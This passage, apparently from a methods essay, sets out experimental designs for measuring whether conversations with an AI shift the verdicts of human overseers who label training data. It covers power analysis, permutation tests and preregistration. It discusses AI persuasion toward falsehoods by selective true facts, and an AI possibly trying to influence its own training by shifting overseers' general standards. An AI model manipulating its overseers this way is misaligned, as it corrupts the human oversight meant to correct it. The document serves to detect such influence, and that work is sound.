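Researchers usually want an 80% chance (the power) of getting a significant result if the effect is real, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin that makes the estimate clear the threshold four times in five. Setting the effect $\delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $N$ gives

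$$N = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times (2f/m + s^2)}{\delta^2}$$

for the concentrated effect. The other two effects use $f/m$ in place of $2f/m$. The table shows the overseers needed in each group for the invented study's effects, with $f = 0.20$ and $s = 0.10$.

| Cases on each list | Concentrated effect, 8 points | Generalized effect, 4 points | Total effect, 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 123 | 294 | 33 |
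| 20 | 74 | 196 | 22 |
| 40 | 49 | 147 | 17 |
| Unlimited | 25 | 98 | 11 |

The study therefore needs 148 overseers altogether to test the concentrated effect with 20 cases on each list. It could test the total effect with 44. The smallest figures in that column are slightly too low, because they don't account for the extra uncertainty in estimating a standard error from so few people.

A study of 74 overseers per group has only about a 40% chance of detecting the 4-point generalized effect. Its 95% confidence interval would be the estimate plus or minus 4.6 points, so a non-significant result would not show that the AI's influence is limited to the cases it discusses. This is a problem because the generalized effect can matter more than the concentrated one for the verdicts used to train a model.

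Only very large studies can detect small effects. In the smallest case from the previous section, the total effect is 5 points and a third of it spreads, which would leave a concentrated effect of 3.3 points. Detecting that would take more than 400 overseers per group with 20 cases on each list.

The value of $s$ is largely a guess, because researchers have hardly begun to measure how much overseers vary in their response to the same AI. With 20 cases on each list, an $s$ of 0.05 would lower the number of overseers needed per group for the concentrated effect from 74 to 56, while an $s$ of 0.20 would raise it to 147. The flip rate matters somewhat less, since a rate of 10% would require 49 per group and a rate of 30% would require 98.

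An AI that changes some verdicts on top of the chance flips makes exposed overseers' changes slightly more variable than $f$ implies. In the invented study, this would raise the required sample from 74 to about 79 overseers per group. Contamination and dropout also raise it. If 15% of controls get the same exposure as the exposed overseers, the expected concentrated effect shrinks to 6.8 points, and if a tenth of all overseers also fail to return, researchers should recruit about 113 per group.

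A company with only 25 overseers per group can still run the study, but any significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect. The standard error of the concentrated effect would be 4.9 points, so an estimate would need to reach 9.6 points to be significant, while the true effect is 8 points.

### When extra cases stop helping

Increasing each list from 10 to 20 cases reduces the number of overseers needed per group by 49. Going from 20 to 40 reduces it by another 25, and going from 40 to 80 by only 12 more. At 40 cases, flips and lasting differences between overseers contribute equally to the variance, since $2f/m = 0.01 = s^2$. With more cases, most of the remaining variance comes from the lasting differences, and only adding overseers can reduce their effect.

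The best number of cases depends on what an overseer costs before judging anything. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest at

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2f}{s^2} \times \frac{\text{fixed cost per overseer}}{\text{cost of one more case on each list}}}.$$

Suppose recruiting and training an overseer takes two hours of paid time and each verdict takes three minutes. Adding one case to each list means four more verdicts, or 12 minutes, so the ratio of costs is 10 and the best number is $\sqrt{40 \times 10} = 20$ cases on each list. The conversations also take time, which lowers this number slightly. If overseers are already on the payroll and need no training, the money is better spent on more people with shorter lists.

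### Repeated baselines

A study can use fewer overseers if each one judges every case more than once before being exposed to the AI. The economist David McKenzie showed in *Beyond Baseline and Follow-up* (2012) that experiments with noisy outcomes have much more statistical power when they measure those outcomes several times.

If the noise in each verdict is independent, the first and second verdicts each contribute $f/2$ to the variance of a change. With $b$ rounds before exposure and $a$ rounds after it, the variance of an average change on one case is

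$$\frac{f}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{a}\right).$$

One baseline round and one later round give $f$, or 0.20, as before. Adding a second baseline round lowers this to 0.15 and reduces the number of overseers needed per group from 74 to 62. A third reduces that number only to 58, because the noise in the single later round remains. Two baseline rounds and two later rounds reduce it to 49, the same as doubling the number of cases.

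These savings are upper limits, because verdicts repeated from memory add less new information than the formula assumes. If the AI's effect fades, averaging two later rounds also mixes a stronger effect with a weaker one. People also get tired of coming back, and only 29 of the 82 people recruited for Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment answered every question in all ten sessions.

McKenzie also found that when measurements are noisy, analysis of covariance works better than subtracting the whole baseline. This method regresses the later outcome on the earlier one and the treatment, which gives the earlier measurement only as much weight as its reliability justifies. It is safe when researchers randomly assign the treatment, but without random assignment it can bring back the false effects that come from matching on first verdicts.

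The invented study already gets much of this benefit from its pairs. If an overseer gave both cases in a pair the same first verdict, the first verdicts cancel out of the gap between the two lists, leaving only the noise in the second verdicts. When a first verdict agreed with the lean, the second agrees with probability $1 - f$, so its variance is $f(1 - f) = 0.16$ instead of 0.20. That lowers the requirement from 74 overseers per group to 64. Pairs based on the pilot group's verdicts lower it less, because individual overseers will often have judged the two cases differently.

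### Why the overseer is the unit

With 74 overseers in each group and 40 cases apiece, the study produces 5,920 pairs of verdicts, which may not be independent. An overseer who trusts the AI may follow it on many cases, so 40 changes from one person contain less information about the AI than one change from each of 40 people.

Treating every verdict as independent amounts to setting $s$ to zero. In the invented study, the standard error of the concentrated effect would appear to be 2.3 points when it is actually 2.8. A test meant to have a 5% false positive rate would have a rate of about 11% for the concentrated effect and about 17% for the generalized effect. Adding cases makes the mistake worse because it shrinks the flip noise, which is the only noise the analysis includes.

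The simplest correct analysis calculates one number for each overseer, the change in agreement on the discussed list minus the change on the undiscussed list. If agreement rose by 30 points on the discussed list and by 5 on the undiscussed list, that overseer's number is 25. The analyst averages these numbers within each group and compares the two averages with an ordinary two-sample t-test. When all overseers judge equal numbers of cases, the difference between the averages equals the triple difference. A regression on individual verdicts gives the same estimate, and clustering its standard errors by overseer allows for any correlation among one person's verdicts.

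If researchers randomise whole teams to reduce contact between the groups, they have to cluster the standard errors by team. Six teams of 25 people then count as six independent observations, not 150. With so few clusters, the usual formulas also tend to underestimate the standard errors, so a permutation test is safer.

### Cases as a random sample

Clustering by overseer accounts for the possibility that other overseers would have responded differently, but not for the possibility that other cases would have given different results. Suppose all the exposed overseers discuss the same 20 cases with the AI, and it happens to have an unusually good argument about three of them. Adding a thousand overseers would give a very precise estimate of the AI's effect on those 20 cases, but that estimate could still be far from its average effect on the cases these overseers usually judge.

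In *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2014), Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed that when researchers generalise from a sample of stimuli to the larger population it came from, adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling. That ceiling can be well below 100% when there are few stimuli.

Let $v$ be the standard deviation of the AI's effect from one discussed case to another. When everyone shares one list, the variance of the concentrated effect becomes

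$$\frac{2}{N}\left(\frac{2f}{m} + s^2\right) + \frac{v^2}{m},$$

ignoring any similar variation on the undiscussed cases. The last term does not contain $N$. With 20 cases and $v = 0.10$, the study needs about 190 overseers per group instead of 74. With $v = 0.20$, no number of overseers would be enough. The AI would have to discuss at least 50 cases, and even then the study would need an enormous number of people.

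Control overseers do not remove this variation. If a drug recall changes everyone's verdict on one case, subtracting the controls' change removes the effect. If the AI makes an unusually persuasive argument on that case, the effect remains after the subtraction because the controls never hear the argument.

Drawing a new list of cases for each exposed overseer prevents a single lucky draw from affecting the whole study. If coin tosses choose one case from each of 20 pairs separately for every overseer, about half the exposed group discusses each of the 40 cases. Giving overseers different cases from a bank of several hundred is better still, although the researchers then have to determine the AI's lean and collect pilot verdicts for every case in the bank.

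Analysts can allow for both sources of variation by fitting a mixed model in which the effect of discussing a case varies by overseer and by case. They don't need to allow for variation between cases if their conclusion concerns only the cases in the study. For example, a company might care only about the fixed set of 40 calibration cases it uses to certify its overseers. Most companies want to know about future cases, so they should use the mixed model's larger standard error.

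### Permutation tests

The formulas above assume that averages over many overseers roughly follow a bell curve. With only a handful of overseers, researchers can instead calculate a p-value from the random assignment. The null hypothesis is that the AI affected nobody, so every overseer would have given the same verdicts in either group. Researchers therefore keep the verdicts fixed and recalculate the estimate for every way the assignment could have turned out. The p-value is the share of assignments that give an estimate at least as far from zero as the real one.

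Suppose three exposed overseers have gaps between lists of 20, 15 and 10 points, and three controls have gaps of 5, 0 and −5. The groups' averages differ by 15 points, and no other assignment gives a larger difference. But there are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six are exposed, and reversing the real assignment gives −15. The two-sided p-value is therefore $2/20 = 0.10$, which is the smallest possible with three overseers in each group.

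The test has to match how the overseers were assigned. If researchers pair the overseers first and toss a coin within each pair, as recommended earlier, there are fewer possible assignments and the smallest possible p-value is larger.

| Overseers per group | Possible assignments, no pairing | Smallest two-sided p | Possible assignments, with pairing | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
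| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |

An unpaired comparison can reach significance with four overseers in each group, but a paired comparison needs at least six pairs. The same limits apply when a company assigns the AI by team. If it randomly gives the AI to three of its six teams, it cannot obtain a two-sided p-value below 0.10, however many people work in each team.

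A study with four overseers in each group and 20 cases on each list can reach 0.029, but it would usually miss an 8-point effect because the standard error of the concentrated effect is about 12 points.

A one-sided test would let a comparison of three against three reach p = 0.05. Researchers could justify it only by deciding in advance that a shift away from the verdict the AI favors, however large, would not count as an effect. That decision is hard to defend when some overseers may react against the AI's arguments.

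### A test within one overseer

Because the cases are drawn at random, researchers can also run another permutation test, which needs no controls and can work with a single overseer. The null hypothesis is that this overseer's verdicts would have been the same whichever case in each pair the AI had discussed. Researchers swap the labels "discussed" and "undiscussed" within the pairs in every combination and recalculate the gap each time. With 20 pairs there are 1,048,576 combinations, so their number is no longer a limitation.

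A pair provides information only if one of its cases ends up agreeing with the AI's lean and the other disagreeing. Suppose the two cases in each pair started with the same first verdict and the same lean, and nine of the 20 pairs end up split this way. If the discussed case is the one that agrees in eight of the nine, the two-sided p-value is $20/512 = 0.039$. The gap is then $(8 - 1)/20$, or 35 percentage points, far larger than the concentrated effect in the invented study. A study would need about 490 cases on each list to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect in one overseer.

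The result applies only to that person and those conversations, and only to the concentrated effect, since swapping labels within pairs cannot detect a shift that both cases share. A small company with three overseers in each group can therefore test the concentrated effect by randomising many cases, but would need more overseers to get a significant result for the total or generalized effect.

When each overseer has a separate random draw, researchers can swap labels independently for each person and combine the results. If all the overseers share one list, researchers have to make each swap for everyone at once, because a different draw would have changed the list for everyone. Swapping jointly also keeps one unusually persuasive case from counting as new evidence each time another overseer judges it.

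### What to preregister

Researchers using this design must make many choices that could change the result, and a preregistration fixes those choices in a dated public document. The best time to file it is just before the random draw, when the researchers have the pilot data, the AI's leans and the first verdicts, but nobody yet knows which overseers will talk to the AI or which cases they will discuss.

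The document should name one main effect. A company that wants to know whether it can use the verdicts for training should probably choose the total effect, while one that wants to know whether particular conversations matter should choose the concentrated effect. If researchers want to give the concentrated and generalized effects equal weight, they can require a p-value below 0.025 for each. This raises the sample size needed for the concentrated effect from 74 to about 90 overseers per group.

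The researchers should also specify the details of measurement, including the exact version of the AI and its instructions, the recorded lean for every case, the dates of each round, and how the analysis will count "unsure". They should publish the code that makes the draws and say whether each overseer gets a separate list. They should also state whether the main scale is percentage points or log-odds and, if they did not randomise the overseers, how large a violation of parallel trends they will allow for.

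Excluding overseers who keep contradicting themselves could leave a group with different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who applied harm ratings less consistently also rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's classification of 18.6% of prompts. Excluding people for changing their verdicts after exposure would also remove some of those whom the AI had persuaded. An attention check before exposure, such as asking whether two identical answers differ, is a safer basis for exclusion.

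Researchers should report the sample size alongside the flip rate, the spread between overseers and the smallest effect that would matter to the company. If the flip rate is very uncertain, they can plan to check it partway through using only the controls' verdicts, and recruit more people if it is higher than they assumed. They should not look at the difference between the groups then. Testing the difference five times at regular intervals and stopping at the first significant result would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%, unless the preregistration sets a stricter threshold for each test.

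Researchers also need to say in advance what would count as finding no effect. A company might decide that a generalized effect smaller than 2 points in either direction is harmless. The whole confidence interval would then have to fall between −2 and 2 before the company could conclude that the AI's influence had not spread. With 20 cases on each list and the assumptions above, this would require about 385 overseers in each group, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

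## What a concentrated difference does and does not show

Suppose that in the invented study, coin tosses decided which overseers talked with the AI and which cases they discussed, few people dropped out, and the 95% confidence interval for the concentrated effect excludes zero. The 8-point effect then shows that discussing a case with this AI changed verdicts on it. Among second verdicts on discussed cases, about 8 more in every 100 agreed with the AI's lean than would have if the AI had discussed only other cases. For an overseer who discussed 20 cases, that is one or two verdicts.

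The 8-point estimate is an average for these overseers and cases over the time between the two dates. It doesn't show whether the new verdicts are better than the old ones, because it would be the same whether the AI had pointed out dangerous drug interactions or talked overseers out of caring about them.

### Why the pattern does not separate corruption from learning

It is tempting to look for the answer in where the change occurred. Someone who has learned a principle should apply it everywhere, so learning ought to spread to undiscussed cases. Someone whom an AI has merely talked into a verdict has nothing to apply elsewhere, so corruption ought to stay on the discussed cases. On this view, the 8 concentrated points are mostly corruption and the 4 generalized points are mostly learning. But learning and corruption can each produce either pattern:

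| | Change stays on the discussed case | Change spreads to other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The AI shows that this answer gives twice the safe dose | The AI explains how to check any dose against body weight |
| Corruption | The AI makes a reckless answer sound careful | The AI persuades the overseer that wrong doses don't matter because users will check them |

Experiments offer a rough example of each. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake and discuss them with an AI. The researchers had removed every item the AI misjudged in testing. Accuracy rose by 21% in sessions with the AI, but by the fourth week people's unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. They had apparently learned true things about particular items without getting better at spotting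 fakes. The fall comes from a before-and-after comparison, so boredom could explain some of it.

Misleading persuasion can be just as local. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the chatbot argued for leniency when a participant had rated an act above the middle of the immorality scale, and for strictness when the rating was below it. The direction did not depend on the merits of the case, yet ratings moved only on the scenarios where the chatbot had tried to persuade participants. Some of the new ratings may still have been better than the old ones. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle, regression to the mean would have looked like persuasion, but the researchers report analyses that ruled it out.

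*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a broad change that many people would endorse. Conversations with an AI raised scores for intellectual humility, roughly a readiness to accept that one may be wrong, and the scores were still higher two weeks later.

A faulty rule learned from an AI can also spread to new kinds of cases. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, had 86 medical students classify tissue samples by their mix of dark and light cells. Some had help from a simulated AI that was usually right but always wrong about one kind of sample. Everyone then classified new samples without the AI. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) report the results in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*. On the kind of sample the AI had misjudged, students who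 had used it made errors 26% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. On evenly mixed samples, which they had never seen before, they chose the category that fitted the AI's error 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. On the remaining samples they were slightly more accurate than the unassisted students. A single shift in how many dark cells a student required before calling a sample diseased could explain all of these results.

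The clearest evidence against the inference comes from an experiment that used the same method to mislead and to correct. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. In the first study, with 1,092 people, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. In exploratory analyses, belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also rose in the first case and fell in the second.

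Searching the transcripts for false statements would not settle the matter either. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the theories by about 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction. The AI could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An overseer's AI could do the same by listing five true strengths of a bad answer.

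We might also expect spreading to be a good sign because a person who notices that they have judged two similar cases differently, and changes one verdict to match the other, seems to be reasoning well. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell argue that such consistency reasoning is a powerful source of change in moral beliefs. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* objects that the three papers they cite as evidence all study order effects, in which people judge a scenario differently depending on which scenario they saw first. If the order determines which verdict people change, consistency reasoning can spread a bad verdict as easily as a good one.

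### What weak evidence remains

The pattern can still shift the odds a little if researchers know something about how this AI argues. Suppose they believe, from earlier studies of the same AI, that 60% of corrupting changes stay on the discussed case but only 40% of improvements do. If corruption and learning seemed equally likely beforehand, a concentrated change makes the probability of corruption

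$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4} = 60\%.$$

Nobody has measured those percentages for overseers, and they could be reversed with a different assistant. If the AI mainly looks up facts about each case, perhaps 80% of improvements and 40% of corrupting changes would stay concentrated. A concentrated difference would then lower the probability of corruption to 33%. An AI trying to influence its own training might also prefer to change a general standard, since that would affect many more verdicts. A change that spread would then be more worrying than one that stayed concentrated.

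Near-duplicate cases give somewhat better evidence, because most facts about one are also true of the other. Suppose the AI argued that an answer about ibuprofen could leave out rare side effects, and the overseer then passed that answer but still failed a nearly identical one about naproxen. The AI's reason applies equally to both, so this suggests that the overseer was going along with the AI more than accepting its argument. Or the overseer may have remembered their old verdict on naproxen and repeated it.

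### A large effect with a triple difference of zero

A concentrated effect of zero is even easier to misread. Suppose that every kind of verdict the exposed overseers gave moved 12 points towards the AI's lean, and that the controls did not move at all:

| Agreement with the AI's lean | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed overseers, discussed list | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Exposed overseers, undiscussed list | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
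| Control overseers, discussed list | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Control overseers, undiscussed list | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

$$\text{concentrated} = (12 - 12) - (0 - 0) = 0 \qquad \text{total} = 12 - 0 = 12$$

The AI has moved the discussed verdicts exactly as far as it did in the original study, but a company that looked only at the triple difference would see no effect. The consequences for training would also be worse, because the AI would have influenced the training data more heavily. If it discussed a tenth of an overseer's cases, average agreement with its lean would rise by 12 points, compared with 4.8 in the original study.

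Researchers would find this change easily by comparing exposed overseers with controls, as long as chance decided who met the AI.

Even the total effect can be zero when overseers' strictness has changed. Suppose the AI makes overseers 12 points more likely to judge any answer acceptable, good or bad, and leans towards "acceptable" on half the cases. Agreement with its lean rises by 12 points on those cases and falls by 12 on the rest, so the total, generalized and concentrated effects are all zero. Researchers should therefore also compare how the share of "acceptable" verdicts changed in the two groups, which would show the 12-point increase.

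### Opposite shifts, slow change and weak studies

An average shift of 8 points towards the AI could mean that every overseer was slightly persuaded, or that half moved 28 points towards the AI and half moved 12 points away. The second case is a bigger problem for a company, because its overseers now disagree with one another much more than before.

The spread of individual results helps tell these groups apart. With 20 cases on each list and the flip rate and spread assumed earlier, the gap between the two lists would have a standard deviation of about 17 points across the controls. If the exposed overseers had split into those two halves, the standard deviation across them would be about 26 points. In Costello and colleagues' first study, the average shifts were similar whether the AI argued for or against the theory, but 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against,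 compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

Some effects may take longer to appear than the study lasts. An overseer can accept a general standard in one conversation and not see a case where it matters until months later. Overseers who rely on the AI to find errors may also get worse at finding them, but only after a long time without practice.

A non-significant result may also mean only that the study was small. More than 60% of studies with 25 overseers in each group and 20 cases on each list would miss a true concentrated effect of 8 points.

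### Adding cases with known answers

To find out whether verdicts got better, researchers can include cases where specialists can establish the right verdict. For example, they might plant a wrong dose in a correct medical answer. They can then use the same four-way comparison to measure accuracy as well as agreement with the AI.

People often cannot tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one without being shown the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions, then discuss five of them with an AI. For some participants the AI always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback,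 the figures were 38% and 48%. Most overseers don't get such feedback, because they judge cases for which the company has no answer key.

Overseers can become more accurate simply by deferring to a mostly accurate AI, so a rise in accuracy does not prove that they learned anything. Overseers who defer would follow the AI just as willingly when it is wrong, so it is important to look at those cases separately.

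A change in strictness can also be mistaken for a change in skill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which medical students practised diagnosis with different kinds of AI support. On 30 later cases that depended on a hidden criterion, students who had received feedback on each practice case were right 56% of the time, compared with 48% and 46% in the two groups without it. But "positive" was the right answer to all 30, so students who had only become readier to say "positive" would have improved too. The feedback group did worse than the others on the 40 cases with known criteria (74%, against 78% and 80%), and overall accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

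Researchers can deal with this by making "acceptable" the right verdict on half the known-answer cases and ensuring that the AI is sometimes wrong in each direction. The objection that these are the wrong cases to test is harder to answer. Companies most need human judgement where specialists disagree or nobody can check the answer. An overseer who resists a bad argument about a dose may still be persuaded by one about whether a joke is cruel.

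### Giving the AI a random side

When cases have no known answer, researchers can still measure how much the AI's choice of side affects overseers' verdicts by randomly choosing which verdict it argues for, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did with their analysts. Suppose 64% of overseers choose verdict A when the AI argues for A, and 36% choose A when it argues for the other verdict, B. Because the cases are the same and overseers were randomly assigned to hear one argument or the other, the 28-point difference can be attributed to the side the AI took.

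The merits of the case cannot explain that gap, because they were the same whichever side the coin assigned to the AI. In cases with a right verdict, the AI argued for the wrong one half the time. If no overseer reacts against the AI, 28 verdicts in 100 depend on which side it argued, and about 14 of those are wrong because of how the coin landed.

Assigning the side at random on questions with known answers shows whether overseers also respond to the merits. In both rows below, overseers would be right half the time without the AI.

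| | Correct when the AI argues for the right verdict | Correct when it argues for the wrong one | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers respond only to the AI's side | 64% | 36% | 28 points | 50% |
| Discussion also improves their judgement | 74% | 46% | 28 points | 60% |

The gap is the same, but in the second row the discussions made overseers 10 points more accurate on average, even though the AI was wrong half the time. Perhaps the AI drew their attention to details that they then judged for themselves.

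Existing experiments mostly resemble the first row. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth in average belief change. Jones and colleagues found one only when people were already very confident in their answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared AI and human persuaders on quiz questions. Humans who argued for wrong answers lowered accuracy to 62.4%, 7.8 points below that of people who took the quiz alone. The AI lowered accuracy more than humans did when arguing for wrong answers, and raised it more when arguing for right ones.

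This works only if the AI follows its instructions. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it did so in only about a fifth of conversations and usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Researchers should still analyse each case by the side they assigned, but they can run a pilot to check whether the model will argue for that side. They should keep the verdicts out of any training data and tell the overseers afterwards what the AI was doing.

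A separate coin toss for each case also hides changes that spread from one case to another, as it did in the analysts' trial. Researchers can study those changes by assigning each overseer one direction, so that half talk with an AI that always argues for a lenient standard and half with one that always argues for a strict standard. Vicente and Matute (2026) used a similar design in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, randomly assigning participants in a simulated diagnosis task to an AI that made either false positives or false negatives. How far people followed the AI did not differ significantly between the two kinds of error. Warnings about AI error helped, but people who had worked with the AI still made more errors than people who had worked alone.

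However, overseers can move towards the AI's side without being corrupted. A reasonable person who hears three good arguments for A and none for B should move towards A. To tell whether an overseer has been corrupted, we need to know whether they would move back after hearing the arguments for B.

### Showing the opposing case afterwards

Researchers can test this fairly easily by giving each overseer the best case for the other side after the second verdict and then asking for a third. The change should shrink if it depended on hearing only one side and persist if it rested on a decisive fact. Of all the tests, this one comes closest to measuring corruption, defined as change that the overseer would reject on full information and reflection, although two short arguments are far from full information.

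Costello and colleagues did a version of this. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, they told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a later study, corrections also reversed the effect of promoting the theories but left the effect of arguing against them intact. Researchers would hope to see this contrast if the test separates corruption from learning.

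The second argument comes last, which may give it extra weight. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, found that people judging an act relied more on whichever information came last, whether that was the intention behind the act or its outcome. An overseer who returns to the old verdict may have recognized that the AI's argument was flawed, or may just be following the most recent argument. In Costello and colleagues' study, belief dropped below its starting level, which fits either explanation.

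Randomising the order of the two arguments measures this problem. Half the overseers discuss the case for A and then hear the case for B, and the other half do the reverse. If 58% choose A when they heard its case last and 42% when they heard it first, the order alone accounts for the 16-point difference. If the two figures are close, the third verdicts are a better guide to what overseers think after hearing both sides. The two arguments should come from equally skilled sources, because overseers will usually side with a persuasive chatbot over a dull paragraph, whatever the merits of each case.

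### Testing the principle on new cases

When verdicts on undiscussed cases have changed, researchers can read the transcripts, write down the principle that the AI relied on most and test it on new cases, ideally including some where the principle applies and others where it only seems to. Suppose the principle is that an answer may leave out very rare side effects. An overseer who has understood it should pass a general answer about hay fever tablets that leaves them out, but fail an answer that omits a rare reaction the user has just mentioned having had before. Overseers who pass both have picked up a cruder rule.

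Transfer alone would not show that the principle was sound. In Vicente and colleagues' study, students repeated the AI's error on samples they had never seen. Someone who tested only whether the students applied what they had picked up would have counted this as successful learning. The new cases therefore need reference verdicts from specialists who have not talked with the AI.

Judging one case can also change a person's verdict on the next, even without any AI. According to *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, order effects are widespread in moral dilemmas. Most people approve of diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one, but disapprove of pushing someone in front of it to save the five. When people judge both, their verdict on one or both often depends on which came first. An overseer who passes the hay fever answer might pass the next answer to be consistent. Researchers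 should shuffle the new cases and give control overseers the same cases in the same orders.

New cases have no first verdict, so researchers can't calculate a change and can only compare the groups' verdicts afterwards. That comparison is unbiased if overseers were randomly assigned to meet the AI. Researchers can make it more precise by writing cases for several principles and randomly choosing which of those principles the AI discusses with each overseer.

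### Judging the cases again later

A retest after a few months can show whether the change lasted, and may reveal one that was slow to appear. Persuasion usually fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 over the same period and was no longer detectable.

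A lasting change in verdicts mainly rules out the possibility that overseers went along with the AI only while talking to it. Persistence is not a reliable sign of learning, since people forget true facts and can keep bad habits for years.

When an effect fades, it matters which group changed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the gap between two groups can change because the comparison group has changed. They examined an experiment reported in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), in which AI dialogue at first reduced belief in psychology myths more than a textbook passage did, but the difference between the groups shrank over two months.

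Suppose the total effect in the invented study falls from 12 points to 7 after three months. The exposed overseers may have dropped from 64% agreement to 59% while the controls stayed at 52%, or they may have stayed at 64% while the controls rose to 57%. The second possibility is mildly reassuring, because the controls may have reached the same conclusion from ordinary experience. But the controls may also have started using an AI, so researchers need to keep logging AI use.

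Researchers sometimes conclude that an effect persisted because they found no significant change between the first test and the retest. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that this is weak evidence. In the intellectual humility study, the estimated effect was 0.187 both immediately and two weeks later, but the confidence interval for the difference included a loss of up to 0.091, nearly half the effect. In the moral judgement experiment, an index of persuasion rose from 0.087 immediately after the conversations to 0.158 two weeks later. The ratings themselves did not differ significantly between those dates, so it is hard to say whether the effect grew, held steady or shrank slightly.

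### Choosing the next test

Few companies could run all of these tests at once, but the first result can help them choose which ones to run. In the table, "near zero" means the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter to the company.

| Result | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated effect 8 points, generalized near zero | True facts about the cases, one-sided arguments, or overseers going along with the AI | Give the AI a random side, then show the opposing case |
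| Concentrated effect 8 points, generalized 4 points | Any of those, plus a sound or corrupted principle | New cases on the same principle, with reference verdicts |
| Concentrated effect near zero, generalized 12 points | A general standard taken from the AI, or an event that affected only the exposed team | Randomise overseers if chance did not assign them, then add known-answer cases |
| Concentrated effect 8 points, generalized −8 points, total near zero | The AI persuades overseers on discussed cases, but they resist its outlook elsewhere | Undiscussed cases at several distances from the discussed ones |
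| Accuracy rises when the AI is right and falls equally when it is wrong | Deference, or arguments that persuade equally well for either side | Show the opposing case, in random order |
| Total effect 12 points at first, near zero at the retest | Forgetting, going along with the AI, or controls catching up | Check which group moved, and test accuracy on known-answer cases |
| All three effects small, with wide confidence intervals | No effect, a small effect, opposite shifts, or slow change | Recruit more overseers, compare the spread of individual results, and retest later |
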